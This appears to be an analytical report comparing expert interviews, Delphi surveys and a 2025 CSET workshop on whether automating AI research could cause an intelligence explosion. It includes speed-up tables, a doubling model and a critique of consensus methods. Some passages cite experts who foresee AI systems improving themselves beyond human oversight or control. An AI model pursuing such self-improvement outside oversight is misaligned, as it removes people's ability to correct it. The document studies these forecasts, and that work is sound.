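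Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found the same division in eight interviews for Epoch AI. All eight participants expected automation over the next five years to centre on work such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. Six stressed that planning is vital to a project, although it takes little dedicated time, much less than engineering. According to Epoch AI, the participants disagreed about when AI would automate engineering tasks, not about which tasks matter. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in *Automating AI Research*. Clark thinks everything needed to automate the engineering is in place, and that models may become creative enough to replace human researchers if scaling trends continue.

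People disagree about that "if". In the 2025 interviews, a professor described AI research as an enormous search through design choices, which AI could carry out with enough computing power, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student who was interviewed doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, but still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of doing pre-training, the first large stage of training a model, within a year or two. The two might make similar forecasts for 2027 and very different ones for 2035.

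In a later Anthropic project on weak supervision, the company's AI agents designed every experiment, a kind of work that Owen's participants had disagreed about. But people set the problem and the scoring, so the project shows little about whether AI can choose a worthwhile problem or judge an idea without an answer key.

### How much faster research would go

Owen's participants disagreed about how far automation would go in five years. Two expected AI tools to have only a modest effect on AI research. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected agents that could automate half or more of their work by writing code and running experiments from plain-language instructions. Their prediction was the closest to what happened at Anthropic within two years.

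Owen then asked participants to suppose that an agent could do certain jobs. One of these jobs was to implement and run a well-defined experiment, such as replacing a model's attention mechanism with a sparser version and measuring the effect. Five of the eight thought such an agent would greatly speed up AI research. One participant said it would automate 60% of their time. If the agent did that part instantly and everything else took as long as before, this participant's projects would finish 2.5 times as fast. Another thought it would save only hours or days in a project lasting months, and saw writing the code yourself as part of understanding the problem.

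The two participants who were pessimistic about automation also doubted that agents with these abilities would speed up research much. Owen points out that they might expect the same AI progress as everyone else but disagree about its usefulness. In a survey that asked only when AI would automate research, this could easily look like a disagreement about the pace of AI progress.

The participants also disagreed about evidence, with each side wanting to measure the kind of automation it expected. The most optimistic wanted tests of agents working alone, while the pessimists put more weight on measuring how much AI tools help human researchers. One pessimist named a possible crux: assistants might raise productivity by 20% to 50% at best, but agents that replaced researchers could bring a sudden acceleration.

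Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The participants imagined a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, which had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much labour, while its computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. The participants estimated how long the company would need to make progress that would normally take several years.

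| Researcher | Normal time | Time in the scenario | Average speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
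| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

Forethought summarises these answers as progress between 2 and 20 times faster, which leaves out the first researcher's lowest figure. The range also doesn't show that researchers 4 and 5 disagreed about how the pace would change over time. Researcher 4 expected three years of progress in under four months, but thought the next seven years of progress would take about three more years, so the pace would fall to a little over twice normal. Researcher 5 expected the first three years of progress to take a year and the next seven to take at most another year. That is closer to an intelligence explosion, whereas researcher 4's numbers look more like a jump followed by diminishing returns. These were rough guesses, and researcher 4 stressed how uncertain they were.

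Most of the five researchers thought computing power would be the main limit, because adding researchers doesn't make experiments run faster. They disagreed about how much more they could get from the same computing power by choosing experiments better. One thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit any further gain. Another thought that a few experiments probably provide most of the value, so an AI company might gain a lot by running more of those. The same pattern made the PhD student doubt AI's judgement. It supports a high forecast if AI can learn to pick the best ideas and a low one if it can't.

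The interview script may have pushed participants towards emphasizing limits. It included an early question about what bottlenecks would remain and a follow-up about any others, though it later listed ways around them. It also didn't specify whether the copies would become more capable as AI improved, which would make the process recursive. Forethought recruited the five participants through existing contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

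Researcher 1's estimate for the first three years now looks low, because METR's figure for Anthropic was already 1.9 while AI was doing only part of the research. METR based its figure on benchmark scores, whereas the researcher was judging overall capabilities, so the two are only roughly comparable.

### Why company researchers and academics differ

In the 2025 interviews, Field counted 21 participants who clearly said whether they saw a continuous path to automating AI research. Twelve expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path. Academics were more divided and more often thought that major obstacles would require conceptual breakthroughs. The comparison includes only six company researchers and seven academics, so reclassifying one academic would change the academics' percentages by 14 points.

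Company researchers said they had watched models improve from inside the companies, and one recalled hearing objections over the years that "just turned out to be false". Academics described a culture of caution. One professor said that someone who does not criticise seems not to know enough, and another participant said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get an academic derided as a crackpot. Field also reports two less flattering explanations. One is that people who believe in the technology may choose to work at the companies, which also offer high salaries and large research budgets. The other is that the companies answer to investors and so have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

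These explanations are mostly participants' theories about themselves and each other, and the interviews were not designed to test them. The four people who had left frontier laboratories provide a little evidence. They should sound more like academics if employers' commercial interests explain company researchers' views, and more like their former colleagues if direct experience does. Their views were mixed, and some may have left because they already disagreed.

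Anonymity makes deliberate hype less likely, because anonymous remarks can't help a researcher impress investors, but researchers may still come to believe what suits their employer. Direct experience probably explains part of the disagreement, because LEAP's experts, few of whom worked at top laboratories, later proved too cautious about AI capabilities. But nobody at these companies had seen AI research run without people, so their experience is better evidence about how soon AI will do the work than about whether progress will then explode.

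LEAP had more than ten times as many experts as the interviews and found few differences between types of expert. The split in the interviews might therefore be due to chance in a small sample. It might also be specific to this question, or to people working on the most advanced models, whom LEAP struggled to recruit.

Participants at the companies said they discussed the subject regularly at work, with encouragement from senior staff. Academics had often thought about it much less, and some of their answers may have been first reactions. The PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all. A professor in China reported that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away and that Chinese companies cared more about applications, but this is one person's account.

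### How reliable the counts are

The lead author alone developed the categories for sorting what participants had said. Nobody calculated inter-rater reliability, which shows how consistently different people sort the same material. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each sort 20 interviews, putting ten under "clear path" and ten under "major obstacles", and they agree on 16. They agree on 80% of the interviews but would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.6, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Without comparing two people's sorting in this way, readers cannot tell whether another person would also have counted 12 participants who expected scaling to be enough.

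The team used an AI model to sort participants' positions for the study's charts. In the published example prompt, which concerned the release of models, the team instructed the model to extract exact quotations, choose a category and note whether the participant had stated the position or only implied it. That makes the sorting easier to check. But the prompt also included the type of organisation each participant worked for. If the model associated academics with scepticism, it could have sorted unclear answers accordingly and exaggerated the split between academics and other participants. The team used similar prompts for other charts.

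Hiding the participants' employers and sorting again would have been an easy test. It may be too late now, because the interviewer told participants that the team would delete the anonymised transcripts when the research was complete.

The number of participants who expected internal deployment depends on how their answers are categorized. According to the study's abstract, 17 of 25 expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A chart in the main text covers the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that a company might sell a weaker version and keep the best model for itself.

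The abstract therefore counts everyone who expected a trend towards internal use, out of all 25 people. The chart counts only those who expected internal deployment outright, and leaves out five people without a clear position. Adding the six people with mixed answers to the ten who expected internal deployment outright gives 16, compared with the abstract's 17. The mixed answers could therefore explain most of the gap, but at least one person must come from another group. Readers could fairly report 68% for a trend towards internal use or 50% for outright internal deployment.

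If the participants are right about internal use, academics in later studies of this kind would be judging from older models than company researchers, and the two groups' views could diverge further even if both reason well.

### What would change their minds

Twenty-two interviews covered milestones or other evidence that would matter to the participant. Coding ability came up most often, in eight. In five, participants wanted a demonstration, such as an AI system training a small model almost entirely by itself. Several cited METR's time horizon. One company researcher guessed that AI was about five doublings away from tasks that take a person 40 hours. At one doubling every four months, AI would get there in spring 2027. Field writes that the trend is getting harder to measure, because tests are hard to build from tasks that take people several days.

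By August 2026, AI had already reached some milestones. In the essay, Field mentions a system that had produced peer-reviewed workshop papers and an agent that repeatedly edits training code, trains a model, and keeps or discards the change. Field does not report whether anyone changed their mind. Sceptics who think ideas are the bottleneck would have had little reason to, since both sides expected AI to get better at coding.

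A researcher at a large technology company suggested that a more useful test would be whether models get better at judging research ideas in areas they were not trained on. Such improvement would be directly relevant to the dispute about ideas, but hard to measure. A forecasting researcher, discussing regulation, observed that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Forecasting questions have the same problem, as LEAP's coding benchmark showed.

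For *Deep limitations* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, including philosophers and neuroscientists, in 2019 and early 2020 about whether deep learning could lead to human-level AI. They named 40 limitations. Cremer identified five issues that optimists and pessimists used to support opposite conclusions: abstraction, generalisation, causal models, planning, and learning by intervening in a real environment. Optimists thought that scaling and trial and error might be enough, while pessimists thought that essential insights were missing.

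The 2025 participants had much the same argument, but about different obstacles. One of Cremer's 40 limitations was that AI could not properly build sentences or break them down by grammatical rules, but language models soon became fluent writers. By 2025, sceptics were more likely to mention creativity or taste. This history is a good reason to distrust confident claims that scaling will never produce some ability. It is weaker evidence about research taste, because models could learn grammar from an enormous number of examples, and examples of great research ideas are rare.

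Cremer also noticed that experts seemed to use words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation" in different senses, so part of the disagreement may have been verbal. Participants in all four studies spoke only to the interviewers, so they never had to agree on a meaning with someone who disagreed with them. Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if deep learning could do them, and that optimists then try to solve those tasks.

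## Delphi studies of AI

The researchers in those interviews did not see one another's answers, whereas experts in a Delphi study see what the others said before the next round. Rowe and Wright trace the method to RAND in the 1950s in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). Its designers wanted to combine a group's knowledge without holding a meeting, where a dogmatic or high-ranking person can dominate.

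### How a Delphi study works

The organisers first choose a panel, for which Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts with different backgrounds. Larger panels cost more, and experiments with panels of 3 to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy between sizes. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more. In a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel answered factual questions over several rounds. They became more accurate on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. People who know little about a subject have no strong reason to keep their first answer, so they move towards the average of other people's guesses. This is a worry for any Delphi study about an intelligence explosion, because nobody has observed one.

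In the first round of a classical Delphi study, experts write down which issues they think matter, and the organisers merge these into a questionnaire. In the next round, the experts give numerical answers. The organisers then send back the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. Experts outside the middle half may have to explain their answers anonymously, and everyone can revise theirs.

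The rounds continue until the answers are stable. Stable answers may still be far apart. Rowe and Wright warn against adding rounds to force a consensus when experts disagree for fundamental reasons, and they think three structured rounds are usually enough. In one experiment, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell.

Organisers often simplify the Delphi method. Most write the questions themselves, and many ask for a single number without reasons, which makes the study little more than a repeated poll. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) defined Delphi broadly as a way of structuring a group's communication so that it can deal with a complex problem, and they considered it more an art than a science. In *Delphi Critique*, Harold Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi studies fell short of professional standards for experiments and opinion questionnaires, including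 those for sampling, reliability and validity. Readers therefore can't infer much about a study's quality from the label "Delphi".

### Consensus and the policy Delphi

In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, a variant of the method. Hsu and Sandford explain in *The Delphi Technique* that it is designed to give policymakers the strongest possible opposing views, whereas a conventional Delphi is designed to reach consensus.

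Suppose the question is whether governments should limit how far companies automate their own AI research. In a conventional Delphi, the organisers would report the median level of support and see whether the panel moved towards it. In a policy Delphi, they would include committed supporters and opponents on the panel and ask each side to answer the other's best arguments. They could consider the study successful even if nobody changed their mind.

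Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more useful than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. A policy Delphi seems well suited to identifying these differences, but it would be less useful for estimating a date or a probability.

### Questions before answers

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to identify the questions that forecasters of AI progress should ask. They invited 32 experts, mainly in economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, the participants answered four open questions: whether AI forecasting could be a well-defined research topic, which questions it should prioritise, which methods it should use, and which important topics it was neglecting.

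The organisers removed duplicates, grouped similar answers and sent the results back for comment. Twelve experts then rated each question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The questions averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. High priorities included how to validate forecasts when only part of the forecast period has passed, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the available measures of AI performance are. The experts found statistical methods more promising than expert judgement, but thought judgement could usefully supplement them.

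With 12 raters, one person switching from 1 to 5 changes an average by a third of a point, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The organisers had also listed the groups of questions by how much interest they thought participants had shown, which may have influenced the ratings. Still, the experts chose their priorities well, since LEAP later had trouble with a coding benchmark of only 15 problems and with a mathematics question that may depend on the date of a prize.

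An open round also lets experts object to how the questions are framed before anyone has to give a number. In such a round, Thomas Dietterich, who read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them, could have proposed better ones.

### The MIT-led study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The MIT-led team took its list of 24 risks from an existing classification, so there was no open first round. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. All three rounds were completed by 214 people (79%).

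For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to the risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it.

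Under business as usual, the average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks. The figure was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6% for competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems). With pragmatic mitigations, the first two fell to 12% and the third to 7%, and every risk stayed at or above 5%. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies the most responsible.

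A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 21.5% chance of mass death. MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues more carefully describe the figures as summaries of expert beliefs, which may not match real-world frequencies.

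The figures are probably too high. The panelists specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and they rated the risks closest to their own work. In earlier research, specialists often gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. Only nine panelists reported working at a frontier AI company, so the study is also weak evidence of what people inside those companies think.

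### How far the answers moved

Saeri and colleagues do not report how much answers changed between rounds, although they have published their data. The experts' comments show that some changed their answers. After reading others' reasons, one expert raised the vulnerability of education to risks from interacting AI systems from "minimally" to "highly vulnerable". Another raised the scores for competitive dynamics, partly because companies in a race might proceed unwisely with recursive self-improvement. Others kept their answers, including one who repeated that almost no one was vulnerable to risks involving the welfare of AI systems. The team chose the published comments partly for their clarity, so we can't use them to estimate how many experts changed their answers.

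The survey form also came pre-filled with each expert's previous answers. This saved time, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. If answers changed little between rounds, the experts may have been firm in their views or just too busy to reconsider them.

They certainly did not end up agreeing about catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for the dangerous capabilities figure runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, which looks narrow, but it describes the uncertainty in the average and not the spread of opinion. The spread can be estimated roughly:

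standard deviation of answers ≈ standard error of the average × √(number of experts)

The interval is 9.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. About 120 experts rated this risk, so the standard deviation was roughly 27 points. Since nobody can answer below zero, such a wide spread around 21.5% means that many experts gave low figures and some gave very high ones, including at least one above 50%.

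Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They suggest that adversarial collaborations might resolve disagreements that remained after the Delphi study.

### Self-improvement in the Delphi studies

The MIT-led study's definition of dangerous capabilities covers eight abilities, including AI development, deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation. MIT Sloan's summary of the study mentions self-improvement, but the experts rated all eight abilities together, so there is no separate figure for it.

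The experts' comments show how broad this category is. One expert argued that AI had already caused severe harm, citing extra casualties from drone warfare in Ukraine. Another worried about AI agents and freely available models spreading faster than anyone could test or regulate them. The study averaged their answers together, although one was about existing weapons and the other about where AI development was heading.

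Experts also discussed self-improvement under misalignment, the risk that AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones. One expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and thought that methods for detecting and controlling misbehaviour might reduce the risk before recursive self-improvement began. An expert writing about interacting AI systems was less worried about a sudden takeoff by the first highly capable system than about many systems working together faster than people could oversee them. Assessing the 24 risks did not require the panel to estimate whether automated research would speed up AI progress, or by how much.

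No Delphi study seems to centre on recursive self-improvement. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, an online Delphi-style survey, includes a related question on whether people could limit an AGI's self-improvement and self-determination and still get the benefits they hope for. The six possible answers range from "yes, and this is easy to do" to "no". One participant predicted that someone would let an AGI improve itself because the gains would be so large. Another thought that limits were possible but might fail in practice without global control.

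Anyone could take part in the survey, and many participants put their names to their comments. The survey also defined AGI as at least as good as humans at working out how to improve itself. Participants could object to this definition, but those who accepted it had already granted something many sceptics doubt.

### How a threshold can hide a camp

Many Delphi studies define consensus as agreement by 70% or 80% of the panel, or as a small enough interquartile range (the distance between the first and third quartiles). Suppose 20 experts rate the statement "Automated AI research would lead to an intelligence explosion" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fourteen answer 4 and six answer 1. Before the next round, two of the six lose patience and leave, and nobody else changes their answer.

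| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts who answer 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Experts who answer 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Share who agree | 70% | 78% |
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Quartiles | 1 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Interquartile range | 3 | 0 |

The panel has reached consensus at a 75% threshold. The interquartile range suggests perfect agreement, even though four people still strongly disagree. The median was 4 in both rounds, so it did not reveal the dissenters.

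Saeri and colleagues used a stricter rule for vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and a majority had to match it exactly. The invented panel would fail this rule in both rounds. The paper defines the majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another, and some of the charts mention only the 90% condition.

This affects the study's finding that consensus was more common at the extremes. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those labelled moderately vulnerable. If the median is 5, at least half the experts must have answered 5, because the scale goes no higher. A requirement that more than half the answers equal the median is then almost automatically met, whereas a median of 3 can occur with very few 3s. The 90% condition is harder to meet at a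 median of 5, because "within one point" covers only two possible answers there, compared with three around a 3, so the finding is more impressive if the team applied only that condition.

A threshold of this kind cannot detect when experts give the same answer for different reasons. Of the 14 experts who agreed, seven might expect an explosion because computing power will be plentiful, and seven because AI will find algorithms that need little of it. A severe chip shortage would make the first seven less confident in their answer but hardly affect the others' confidence.

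### Four kinds of agreement

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, proposed classifying agreement by experts' reasons as well as their ratings.

| Category | Ratings | Reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | At least 75% on the same side | Clearly shared and generally applicable |
| Conditional | Varied | Experts agree on the conditions under which the statement holds |
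| Operational | 67–74% on the same side | The others have only minor reservations |
| Divergent | No coherent agreement | Incompatible |

The conditional category is the most useful addition because it separates disagreements that produce identical ratings. Suppose six experts split evenly over whether AI agents that run their own experiments would make AI progress much faster. If all six explain that it depends on how many chips the agents have, their disagreement is conditional, because they agree about the mechanism and a more precise statement would remove the dispute. If three think progress comes from rare insights and three think it comes from steady trial and error, they are divergent.

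Speed and Metwally tested the scheme on advice about insomnia and exercise training, and nobody seems to have applied it to forecasts about AI. The exercise panels each had six senior experts, who answered in a single round. In a panel of that size, agreement is 67% if four people are on the same side and 83% if five are, so one person can move a statement from operational to strong agreement. The scheme also has no obvious category for the 14 experts above, who gave the same answer for different reasons.

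The findings depend heavily on the facilitator, who coded the experts' reasons and decided which apparent disagreements were conditional. A facilitator with firm views about AI progress could mistake a clash of paradigms for an unstated condition. Having two people classify the statements independently would reduce this risk.

### Conformity and dissent

Critics of Delphi worry that experts move towards the group just to fit in. Anonymity only partly protects against this, because experts can still see when almost everyone else disagrees with them.

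The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that Rowe and Wright ran in 1996. One group of participants answered again without any feedback, a second saw the average forecasts, and a third saw other participants' reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to become more accurate. The other two groups made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Because even people without feedback changed their forecasts, not all movement in a Delphi is conformity, and some of it may be noise. The lesson for organisers is to share reasons and not to treat convergence as a sign that the panel is learning.

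Delphi panels have a fairly good record. Rowe and Wright count five studies in which the panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate, and one tie. The panels were also more accurate than the simple average of answers from people who never interacted in twelve studies, and less accurate in two, with two ties. But many of the participants were students, and some of the questions were about facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. There is no comparable record for forecasts of transformative AI.

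The MIT-led team showed panelists both the spread of ratings and the written reasons. Some panelists still disagreed with the others. One complained that others ignored how often users deliberately provoke AI into producing toxic content, and another was surprised that so few shared a concern about arts and recreation. However, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If dissenters were more likely to leave, the final panel would look more united than the original. Speed and Metwally cite Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their participants.

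Panelists also saw summaries above the comments, and AI wrote at least some of these summaries. One expert argued against a sentence in a summary, and another seems to have mistaken a line from a summary for a fellow panelist's opinion. A summary that makes a minority view sound weak could create pressure to conform even when comments are anonymous, though experts in this study could check the original comments.

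Organisers could instead let experts explain their answers in person, as CSET did at its workshop. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with a method in which panelists talk between rounds but still give their final answers privately. Some studies found that talking made panels more accurate, others found no difference, and one found Delphi more accurate.

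## The 2025 CSET workshop on automated AI research

At CSET's workshop in July 2025, people with opposing views on automated AI research could question one another in person. Two months earlier, Helen Toner, one of the organisers, had described three open technical disputes behind AI policy in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025). One was how much AI can improve AI. Google had already used its Gemini model to speed up model training by 1%, which saved millions of dollars. Such gains might grow, or they might stay small because of bugs, poor research judgement and physical limits.

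### A day and a half behind closed doors

The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The organisers wanted to explain automated AI research to people outside the AI companies, few of whom had heard of it, and to find out why informed people disagree about it. Participants discussed how AI already helps with AI research, worked through the consequences of several possible trajectories, and looked for indicators of which trajectory the world is on.

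Some of the evidence about the present was anecdotal. One machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken the researcher hours. A company employee had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. These anecdotes show that company staff used the tools, but not how much faster research went as a whole, because people had picked tasks that suited the models.

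Toner and colleagues don't say how many people took part, how the organisers chose them, whether anyone voted or how the group ranked the indicators. Toner said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Approaching the AI Event Horizon?*, 2026) that the workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The report has 14 authors, who thank six other participants by name, so at least 20 people took part if every author attended.

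*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier two-day workshop on the same subject and is more explicit about its size, which was 20 participants. They reached general agreement on how the risks might arise, on two thresholds and on four policy recommendations, whereas CSET's participants did not settle on strong recommendations. The difference may come as much from the questions as from the people, since a group can agree on precautions without agreeing on how likely the danger is.

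The missing details make it hard to weigh the main point on which CSET's participants agreed. Toner and colleagues report a "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing for it, but anyone who thought it impossible may have been less likely to be invited or to accept. The authorship is also uneven, since Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is a co-author, while Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the more sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*, took part in the workshop but not in the writing.

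### Same words, different models

Most participants with strong views either expected AI to automate most or all AI research quickly and then become extremely capable, or expected slower progress and an early plateau. The organisers repeatedly saw participants talk past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works.

Asking only when AI will do 90% of AI research can record agreement between people who expect very different outcomes. Suppose Elena and Farid both expect it by 2028. Elena thinks AI will be unable to do the last 10% for decades, so research can become at most ten times as fast. Farid thinks AI will take over the last 10% by 2029 and then improve without people.

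Toner and colleagues describe four models in words and rough sketches. They present the models as forces that may all operate to some degree. They don't report how many participants held each one. The sketches of the two models in which people stay involved come from a post Kapoor wrote after the workshop.

### Explosion or fizzle

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI takes over a growing share of AI research. At first it might make researchers 20% more productive, then ten times, a hundred times and a thousand times as productive. Some tasks are hard to automate, but faster research soon overcomes the difficulty. If the improvements keep compounding, they lead to an explosion in which AI becomes far more capable than people.

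The same process can also fizzle. AI still takes over more of the work, but each unit of input, such as computing power, yields too little new science to keep the loop going, so capabilities level off fairly early.

A simple feedback model shows how small the difference between the two can be. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Assume that AI does all the research, that AI twice as capable does it twice as fast, and that the hardware stays the same. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but AI does that research at twice the speed:

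time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
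| Second doubling | 10.7 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Tenth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| All ten | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

The two outcomes are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 10.7 months in one case and 14.3 in the other, and measurements of AI progress, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, are imprecise.

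In the model, r above 1 also isn't enough for what most people mean by an explosion. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as capable, take more than six years with r at 1.2 and less than three years with r at 3. But r can't stay at 1.2 forever, because the formula would then produce infinitely many doublings in just over nine years. With r at 0.8, progress slows but never stops, so a true plateau would require r to keep falling or software to reach a ceiling.

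A fizzle can begin with a burst of fast progress. If handing the research to AI made it ten times as fast from the start, every time in the table would shrink tenfold, and ten doublings would take about two and a half years even with r at 0.8. People would disagree about whether to call that an explosion or a fizzle. One of the researchers Forethought interviewed expected such a burst.

### Amdahl's law and the expanding pie

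Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how little it helps to speed up one part of a process if the other parts stay slow. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 90 for writing code and running experiments, and 10 for deciding what to study. If AI does the 90 days' work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. If AI makes that work only five times as fast, perhaps because a person still works alongside it, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up is about 3.6-fold. Toner and colleagues use "automation" for both cases unless AI runs the entire process. They consider this a reasonable simplification, but it obscures the important difference between a tenfold speed-up and a 3.6-fold one.

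People who hold this model expect AI to automate coding and experiments but not tasks such as inventing new research programmes or running data centres. They therefore expect research to advance at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.

Both camps could accept Amdahl's law. Under it, automating 90% of the work at unlimited speed allows a tenfold gain, 99% a hundredfold gain and 99.9% a thousandfold gain, the same multipliers as in the explosion story. Elena and Farid disagree about whether the share of the work that AI cannot do will stop shrinking.

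The law also assumes that the remaining work stays the same. It might shrink, if AI can run so many experiments that choosing badly costs little. It might also grow, as it does in the expanding-pie model, where automation keeps creating new work that only people can do. Suppose the team with the 10-day project finds that it now needs another 15 days to check what AI has done. The project takes 25 days, and research is four times as fast instead of ten. Later AI learns to do the checking, and the team discovers something else that needs a person. (Code review at Anthropic is an early example.)

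In this model, research may still move very fast, but people remain central to it. Measures of automation could therefore mislead, because AI could take over every task that researchers did in 2025 while people stayed fully employed on tasks that nobody had listed then.

Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that sceptics support this model with the history of computing, in which programmers stopped using punch cards and writing machine-level code and moved on to higher-level work. The precedent is reasonable, but unlike a compiler, an AI system that learns quickly might take over new tasks as soon as people identify them. The argument therefore depends on whether new tasks appear faster than AI can learn them.

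Toner left the workshop with two main questions: whether AI will replace everything that people do in AI research and, if it does, how soon other bottlenecks will limit progress. In the Amdahl's law and expanding pie scenarios, people still do some of the work. The explosion and fizzle scenarios both have AI doing all of it, but they differ on how soon other bottlenecks limit progress.

In the podcast, Toner also described a framework that is not in the CSET report. If AI progress follows an S-shaped curve, people can disagree about how long the slow start lasts, how steep the middle is and how high the top is. They usually expect either a short start, a steep climb and a high ceiling, or the opposite of all three. Two options for each part give eight combinations, and Toner would like to hear more about the other six. Toner's own default expectation is close to a plateau above human level,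 which would still transform the world. That view fits neither of the main groups at the workshop, so sorting participants into two camps left out at least the lead organiser's view.

### Why new data may not settle the argument

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle the dispute in advance, because each side's assumptions let it treat unwelcome results as temporary. In 2025, for instance, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that the models will catch up once that software improves.

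AI can do a growing share of research tasks, and people who expect fast progress argue that each automated task helps to automate the next. People who expect slow progress reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to define and grade, so it will only reach the next obstacle sooner. Charles Foster of METR makes a related point in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, where he says that a benchmark of self-contained, easily checked tasks is an early warning sign because there is a big gap between such tasks and what AI research requires.

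An argument at the workshop supports the workshop report's conclusion. In the first session, Larsen, Kapoor, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic disagreed so fiercely that they kept arguing through the coffee break. Carlini kept asking the others at what point their predictions would first differ. They found that they expected much the same in 2026 and 2027, up to the point where AI might start improving itself without people, and some of them later contributed to a joint statement of what they agreed on. Toner was disappointed that their predictions were so similar, because it means that the years before a possible intelligence explosion may give little warning of it.

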